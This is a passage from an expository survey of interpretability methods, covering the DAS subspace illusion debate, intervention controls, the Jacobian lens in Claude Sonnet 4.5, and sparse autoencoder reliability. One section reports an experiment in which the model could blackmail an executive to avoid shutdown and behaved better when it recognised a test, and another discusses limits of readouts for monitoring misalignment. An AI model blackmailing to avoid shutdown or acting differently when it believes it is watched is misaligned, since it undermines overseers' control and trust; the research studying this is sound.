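They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this information to avoid that name and copy the other one. Patching it in from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should therefore make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

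Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the residual stream after layer 8 and another on the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which the earlier work had found to contribute little. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch closed, and how often "John" became the model's answer. A value above 100% for the gap means that "John" scored higher on average.

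| What they patched | MLP: gap closed | MLP: answers changed | Stream: gap closed | Stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it closed almost half the gap. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the patch's effect.

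Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later layer, so they counted a direction there as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads could not read it through their queries. Removing the disconnected part of the DAS direction made little difference. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to the DAS direction differently for the two name orders, which fits the earlier account of the circuit.

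In the most convincing control, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden units of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This closed more of the gap than the original MLP direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about name order, so the patch must work because the MLP sits between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it.

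A stronger version of the effect appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single direction in an MLP's activations could often make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This change disappeared when patching only the part of the direction connected to the MLP's output, or when patching the whole MLP. In layers 20–35, single-direction patches closely approximated ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing an MLP's output matrix. This may explain why ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

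### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and they see these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. They first argue that in the tiny network, even h₃ fails when its disconnected part is removed. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

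However, this calculation leaves the connected part shorter than length one. Subspace patching uses directions of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes the output 5 again. The same is true of v, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and every connected part points along it. We therefore can't use the tiny network to judge whether the test works. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but their more general point still holds, since a direction that the model uses may well have a disconnected component.

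They also consider an IIA of 4% in the MLP a failure to find anything, and note that the gap measure can exaggerate tiny changes. For example, the gap halves if the probabilities of the two names go from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the initial gap in GPT-2 was large. The correct name was about 33 times as likely as the other, and closing 47% of a typical gap reduces that to between 6 and 7 times. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the answer, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

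The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS could then succeed by finding any direction that produces the source's answer, so the result is weak evidence about DAS trained on many examples. The result is more relevant to ROME, which also changes one fact at a time.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order search, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about how to describe the MLP. One could say that it contains two subspaces that both represent name order and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely. The random MLP seems to me to support them, because the direction shows what a patch can make the model do, which is weak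 evidence about what the model does without one.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, changing the activation along the DAS direction closed 141% of the gap, while changing the whole activation closed 124%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

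Suppose the source activation differs from the base activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.207. The increase is larger because this patch also moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. Patching the perpendicular component too would move that coordinate back and lower the output by about 0.207.

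The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to choose directions that have a larger effect than changing the whole activation. At the last activation before the output, the median DAS effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the whole activation, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising any difference from the whole-activation effect, and the median discrepancy fell to 3%. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective.

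At 16,489 of 18,221 earlier places in six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess, so many of the learned directions worked partly by changing how much later positions attended to the patched one. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small.

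This weakens but doesn't refute Makelov and colleagues' advice to run DAS on the residual stream. The stream may have no completely disconnected directions, but the uneven sensitivities that Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-2 imply that some are nearly disconnected, at least for the next token.

Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation even when the direction isn't illusory. Illusory directions also don't always produce this excess. In the tiny network, patching along v has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal that v is illusory.

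### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, allows any invertible map from activations to new coordinates. One applies the map, swaps some coordinates and maps back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that an unrestricted map can perfectly match practically any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves.

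The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. These two assumptions explain most of the result. Under the first, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and write them into the new coordinates. Under the second, the inverse map can turn any edited set of coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer.

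The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments succeeded on networks that did not. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models on a version of the name task. They reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, and could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. In a separate small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the last layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. An analyst's conclusions about where the network stores its variables would therefore depend on which maps were allowed.

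A high IIA is therefore informative mainly because the maps are restricted to linear ones. Some evidence for this comes from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible maps did so from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

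*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. (The weekday circle needs two dimensions, but they form a linear subspace.) I think this is weak evidence that none exist, since most searches use linear maps and could easily miss a non-linear representation.

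### Controls for interventions

A successful patch shows at most that the subspace is sufficient to change the answer. The table lists checks that can rule out other explanations.

| Control | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| Patch the whole activation | the subspace has more effect than the model produces there |
| Patch only the complement | the rest of the activation can also change the answer |
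| Remove the subspace | the model doesn't need it |
| Use random subspaces of equal size | almost any subspace would do |
| Leave out disconnected directions | the effect depends on waking a dormant direction |
| Repeat the search with random weights | the search can create what it finds |
| Test on new kinds of input | the subspace fits only the training examples |

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tests both a subspace and its complement. A model solved 40% of relation problems without worked examples in the prompt and 66% with them. Patching the whole activation from prompts with examples into prompts without them raised accuracy to 65.5%. Patching only a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, while patching only the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40%. The complement still contributes, because the last five points appeared only when both parts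 were patched together.

A model may not need information that a probe can find. In a test planned in advance, *ORION* (2026) removed eight directions from which a probe could recover the intermediate state of a computation, and accuracy stayed at 88.2%. Removing eight random directions lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Removing the top eight principal components lowered it by 15 points, which shows that the test could detect damage. A null result can still mislead if the model has a second copy of the information, which is one reason the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with removal and other interventions.

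Random subspaces can score surprisingly well. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3B chooses between two values of an attribute, such as an object's colour in reality and in a painting. Patching along the difference between the average activations for the two cases scored 0.583. Without a random baseline, that score might have looked like a partial success, but patching along one random direction scored the same. A learned four-dimensional subspace gave full control.

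A random subspace of the same size isn't always a fair control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a random subspace had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the one under study. But a random ten-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream holds only about 0.2% of an activation's squared length, and the studied subspace held much more. Its larger effect could therefore mean that the subspace is special, or merely that the model uses it a lot. The comparison also used only one random draw. A better control would be several random subspaces that each hold about the same share of the squared length as the studied one.

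Testing on new inputs reveals some failures that the other controls don't. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, their non-linear maps no longer reached a high IIA. But the direction Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP worked on new names and templates, so generalisation doesn't rule out the subspace illusion.

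## The Jacobian lens: a small component that controls what the model reports

Patching requires a direction to patch along. DAS searches for one on each new task and can find directions the model never uses. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead supplies a direction for every token in the vocabulary, calculated from the model's derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a component with less than a tenth of the variance has most of the influence on what the model reports.

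### From averaged derivatives to J-space

If we nudge the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final-layer activations at position t and at every later position t′ shift in response. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t holds the rates of these shifts. For a single text, it mixes what the activation generally inclines the model to say with whatever that text happens to do with it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

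J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and texts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one square matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what it contributes to the final layer, and the model's own last steps turn the result into a probability for every token:

readout(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The J-lens vector for a token is its row of W_U J_ℓ. For example, the vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small push raises that token's score the most, on average over contexts and over present and future positions.

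A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream, so every activation is a linear combination of them. J-space contains only the points that can be written as a combination of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. The non-negative combinations of each set of k vectors form a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. Like the set of SAE reconstructions, J-space is not a subspace, so no single matrix can project activations onto it.

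Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use gradient pursuit to search for an activation's coordinates in J-space. At each step, the algorithm picks the J-lens vector with the largest dot product with the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It then adjusts the weights of all the vectors picked so far, moving them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

The four-direction dictionary from earlier can stand in for the J-lens vectors. For (6, 3, 2), the dot products with a, b, c and d are 6, 6.67, 3.4 and 2, so the search starts with b at a weight of 6.67. Subtracting 6.67b leaves (1.56, −1.44, −0.22), which a matches best, so the next step adds a with a weight of 1.56. Further adjustments would bring the weights to their best values, 2.8 for a and 4.8 for b.

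The search never drops a vector it has picked. The vector (6, 6, 8) equals both 6a + 10c and 9b + 5d. Given this vector, the search picks b and then d, even if the model stored a and c.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in J-space, which gradient pursuit approximates, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Because the J-lens vectors span the stream, any nonzero remainder has a nonzero dot product with at least one of them. In the first example, the remainder is (0, −0.2, 0.4), which has a dot product of 0.4 with d. The non-J-space component is only the part that a short list of J-lens vectors fails to cover, and a larger k would move some of it into the J-space component.

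### How much of an activation J-space covers

To count the active J-lens vectors, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues kept adding them until the next one improved the reconstruction less than the next vector from an equally large set of random directions would. The median count was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 between 38% and 92% of its depth. With that many vectors, J-space explained at most 10% more of the variance than the random set did.

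The random set matters because the best matches from a large dictionary will always capture part of an activation by chance. In a stream of 5,000 dimensions, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would capture roughly 7% of an activation's squared length.

Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the top 25 across the middle layers combined, and one or two at a single layer. With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all the words appeared after the model had read only the first few. A word in the readout may therefore represent its category or a related concept.

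### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They split this vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

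They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another. To swap two J-lens vectors, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the two weights that best rebuild h from the two vectors, allowing for their overlap. σ exchanges these weights. The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model report rugby.

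A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The experiment also used a probe for each intermediate concept, built from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Each probe was split using 25 J-lens vectors, and the J-space component accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance.

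| Direction of the swap | New item in the top five answers | Two-step answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Non-J-space component | 5% | 28% |
| Non-J-space component, J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Clamping means holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers cannot write the new concept back into J-space.

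Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues rescaled all the changes in the naming experiment to the same size, which affects how to interpret the gap between 59% and 5%. The J-space component has 6.5% of the concept vector's squared length, or about a quarter of its length. If the common size was that of the whole concept vector, they stretched the J-space component almost fourfold and the other component hardly at all. In that case, the result shows that J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but not that they account for most of the effect at their natural size.

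Strength alone does not explain the gap. In another experiment, they injected each component and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The non-J-space component produced few reports even at strengths several times larger.

Another problem is that the J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on output tokens, and the naming experiment measures an output token, so the 88% is mostly a check that the method works. The 0% under clamping may also be close to automatic. Near the end of the network, J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix, so the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is nearly the same vector that sets that token's final score. Holding its coordinate fixed in every layer would block almost any computation that leads the model to say "Rugby", including one that didn't use J-space in earlier layers.

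The two-step experiment is better evidence, since the swapped concept is never the output and the clamp does not fix the answer's coordinate. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the non-J-space component acts mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space. But 28% is nearly half the success rate of the J-space component, so the two components are much less clearly divided here than in the naming experiment.

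Swapping the vector for "spider" might have worked only because that vector contains a trace of "8". To check, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the vectors for intermediate steps, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then looking up its number of legs.

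A single vector can also serve several purposes. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector in prompts about the capital, language and continent changed the answers to match. Over 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. It mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens.

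### Removing the strongest J-lens vectors

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at every position, over a band of layers, and removed the activation's projection onto each. They spared the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from giving its answer.

In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements, picking the odd one out, and extracting an answer from a passage. Scores on analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, Caesar ciphers and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer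 directly.

Their explanation is that J-space supports flexible reasoning, while practised operations run without it. But the two groups of tasks also differ in answer format. In the first, the model mostly chooses between given options or copies from a text. In the second, it has to produce the answer itself, so moderate damage of any kind would probably show up more. Trivia and multiple-choice knowledge questions both require recalling facts, yet only trivia performance suffered. Offering options for the same trivia questions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

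The comparison with random directions is also weak if the random directions capture far less of the activation than the tested directions do, as in the persona-subspace study.

A more convincing test kept the information the same and changed only the task. The model was given a Spanish passage, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks. The test used only eight passages, but the swap changed the answers to the questions almost every time, so the model must have a second way of tracking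 the language that the swap doesn't affect.

A J-lens vector can have different functions at different layers. Given a sentence that implied France, the model could still name the country after the "France" vector was ablated in the earlier J-space layers. When the task was to name any country *except* the one implied, the same ablation made the model output "France" about five times as often.

### Why low variance and a large effect go together

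Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show what the averaging selects for. For a unit vector v,

|J_ℓ v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the final layer's response to a push along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). None of the factors depends on variance, so a direction that the averaging favours can explain very little or very much of it. J-lens vectors are mixtures of such directions, weighted by how well their effects align with each token. It is therefore unsurprising that a small component can have a large effect.

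Because the J-lens averages effects over contexts, it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. Suppose a push along one direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while a push along another direction always raises it by 0.5. The first direction has four times as large an effect in every context, but its average effect is zero. Averaging the sensitivity matrix G from the KL formula avoids this problem because the effects are squared and so cannot cancel.

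This selection affects some of the evidence that J-space is a "broadcast" format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that MLPs respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but no more strongly to the output directions of single MLP neurons than to random ones. However, MLPs should respond strongly to J-lens vectors if the method selects directions with large downstream effects. Principal components would be a harder comparison, because Ostrow and colleagues found that they also have large average effects on the final layer. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the J-lens directions after the first five.

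Although the average covers all later positions, some count for much more than others. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian in Qwen3-8B for each pair of source and target positions. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs joined a position to itself or a near neighbour, especially in later layers. Others involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Much of the readout therefore concerns the model's output over the next few tokens.

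One test of the lens counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept reached the top ten. Rebuilding the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but using only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. Leaving out the pairs that join a position to itself reduced the count to 15.0 and also made the readout worse at predicting the next token, so detecting intermediate concepts cannot be cleanly separated from predicting the next token. A higher count does not necessarily mean a more accurate lens, because the count does not penalise irrelevant words.

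Yan and colleagues also prove that the averaged Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the final activations if activations followed a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that the real distribution is far from normal, partly because of massive activations. The two positions are close, since Yan and colleagues themselves estimate the resulting bias and find that it grows towards the early layers. This bias may be one reason readouts from the first third of a network are mostly noise.

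### Other lenses and longer words

The J-lens is related to two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It works well near the output but assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The tuned lens fits a linear map and an offset at each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

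On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, without first producing "Mars".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens vector for the same concept. Through most of the network, however, the tuned lens predicted the next token best and the J-lens worst. Agreement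 with the output is therefore a poor way to choose a lens for studying intermediate steps.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found 25 suppressed tokens with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens between 61% and 94% of Minerva-7B's depth. The gap was two or three tokens in the other depth ranges.

None of these lenses has a vector for a word that takes several tokens. In the J-lens readout, "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that stop just before w, and computed

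t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is that average, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say w from the others.

On two-step questions, the J-lens became much less reliable for both reading and swapping the intermediate concept as that concept took up more tokens. The template lens worked about equally well regardless of token count. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens could not do. The single-token limit is therefore a limit of the J-lens rather than of the model. Some of the 93% of a concept vector that lies outside J-space may be reportable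 content that has no one-token name.

### A high rank is not a coordinate

The readout and the J-space coordinates are easy to confuse. The readout ranks tokens by the dot products of their J-lens vectors with the activation, while a coordinate is a weight in the sparse reconstruction. In the example of (6, 6, 8), c has the second-largest dot product but a weight of zero, because b and d account for the whole activation.

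Mazaheri compared the readout with the J-space coordinate at layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, for tokens naming the language of a passage. The rank correlation between them was 0.24, and the coordinate was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A concept could have a coordinate of zero even when it ranked third in the readout, and a nonzero one when it ranked 13,332nd. The coordinate also changed by a factor of 9.1 depending on k. A result about the top of the readout may therefore not hold for J-space.

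Mazaheri then tested whether a change in the readout predicts a change in the answer. Each prompt contained a table matching languages to symbols, followed by a passage. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Patching in activations from a passage in another language should make the model look up that language in the original table. Mazaheri patched the residual stream, the attention output or a single attention head at layer 39, and measured everything after the final normalisation, so the arbitrary scale of each layer had no effect.

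| Patched component | Rise in the new language's readout | Rise in its symbol's score margin |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| Attention output | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 |

The readout column is measured in powers of ten of the token's rank. The three patches shifted the readout by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. The residual-stream patch produced the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, the attention patch in one and the head patch in none. The attention patch had some effect, so it is not a case of the subspace illusion. Still, the size of a readout shift is a poor indicator of how much a component affects the answer.

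The J-lens vectors still affect the model's output. When Mazaheri removed the new language's vector from the patched stream at layer 39, the predicted symbol appeared 11–19 percentage points less often. Removing a random direction with an equally large component of the activation made almost no difference, nor, on average, did removing other languages' vectors. The effect persisted after Mazaheri made the vector perpendicular to those of the 19 other languages. However, at least half of the patch's effect remained after the new language's vector was removed, so something else in the stream also carries the language.

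### Presence and absence

J-space coordinates, combined with an intervention, can support the claim that a concept contributes to a behaviour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. When they removed the J-lens vectors for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test was evidently one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since it still refused in 93% of the runs.

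A readout that has not been checked with an intervention is better treated as a lead to follow up. In a public test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions that were hard for it to verify, such as counting problems. Each question included a planted hint towards a wrong option, and the readout was used to detect when the model had followed the hint without mentioning it. The tester chose a list of telltale readout words using two phrasings of the hint, then tried the list on 282 examples with three other phrasings. The readout did no better than counting words in the model's written reasoning. The test covered only one behaviour in one small model, but it included a baseline, which a striking example of a readout lacks.

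The absence of a word from the readout supports much weaker conclusions than its presence. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the J-lens coordinates of counts in the forties for those of counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model must have been tracking the length in both cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents such counts along a curve, which need not line up with the J-lens vectors for number words.

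Probes also detect information that ranks low in the readout. In Sonnet 4.5, a past-tense sentence raised a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the probe's J-space component, while "past" stayed far down the readout. Mazaheri found that a single linear probe could identify a passage's language whichever question followed it. Even when the question was only whether the passage contained a question mark, the probe was right 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The language's rank in the readout, by contrast, rose when the task required it.

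An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a plan or a suspicion. The concept may have no one-token name, its effects may cancel in the average, or the model may use the concept in a form it does not report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that monitoring J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. They point out that a behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might not use J-space at all, as with the line breaks.

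## Controls with known answers and repeated training runs

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether the coordinates an SAE finds are the model's own or artifacts of the method. But researchers can test the method on data where they know what it should find.

### Artificial activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, then trained SAEs on them. The smallest dataset had five features at right angles to each other. Each was present 40% of the time, for an average of two per activation, and one tended to occur with each of the other four.

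An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five feature directions perfectly. With an average of 1.8, the SAE mixed some of the common feature's direction into each of the other four, even though it had started training from the correct answer. When the common feature instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, the SAE mixed a negative amount of its direction into the other four.

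A case with two features shows why training moves away from the correct answer. Let the features be f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), and allow the SAE only one active feature per activation. Compare the correct dictionary with one that replaces g with the mixture (0.6, 0.8):

| Activation | Share of data | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| f only, (1, 0) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
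| g only, (0, 1) | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| both, (1, 1) | 10% | 1 | 0.04 |
| neither, (0, 0) | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When both features are present, the correct dictionary can rebuild only one of them. The mixed dictionary rebuilds most of both, which outweighs its error when g occurs alone. If two active features are allowed, the correct dictionary has no error, while the mixed one still can't rebuild g exactly without a negative weight.

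The same thing happened in a larger dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With only five active features, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against sparsity, which here would make the wrong dictionary look better.

When too few features were allowed to be active, every learned feature was a mixture. Allowing too many also produced mixtures, but many of the learned features were still correct. Lowering the number to 11 during training led to the correct features, while raising it to 11 from below left many of them wrong.

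In a real model, nobody knows how many SAE features should be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, which was lowest at the correct sparsity in their artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply below about 200 active features, and sparse probing worked best at around the same number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features, and the 10 to 150 that McDougall and colleagues aimed for in Gemma 3 also looks low by this standard.

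The figure of 200 is much less certain than the results on artificial data. One of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a wide range, so it can rule out very low settings but can't identify the best one. At 750 active features, some features in Gemma seemed to become purer and others more mixed, so there may be no single correct number of active features for a whole dictionary.

### Models that have learned nothing

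Another control is to train an SAE on a transformer with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) did this for Pythia models of many sizes. It scored the features with automatic interpretation. In this method, one language model describes a feature from examples of where it fires, and a model then uses the description to predict where else it fires. In many settings, SAEs trained on random transformers had similar interpretation and reconstruction scores to those trained on trained transformers.

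*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper cites similar false positives for probes, SAEs and even causal analyses of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

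The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because the salmon's signal was noise, while a transformer with random weights still receives real text. Its residual stream starts with a different vector for each token, and the random layers don't necessarily erase those differences. A feature that fires on "Tuesday" may therefore accurately describe the activation, even though the model has learned nothing about Tuesdays. The control shows that a good score is weak evidence of anything the model learned, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

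Repeating SAE training can distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many features reappeared across runs in the trained model but few did in the random one, although automatic interpretation could still give the random model's features high scores.

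### How many features come back

Even in trained models, features recur less often than one might hope. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

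Training runs of an SAE with 131,000 features on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for an SAE with 32,000 features in Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

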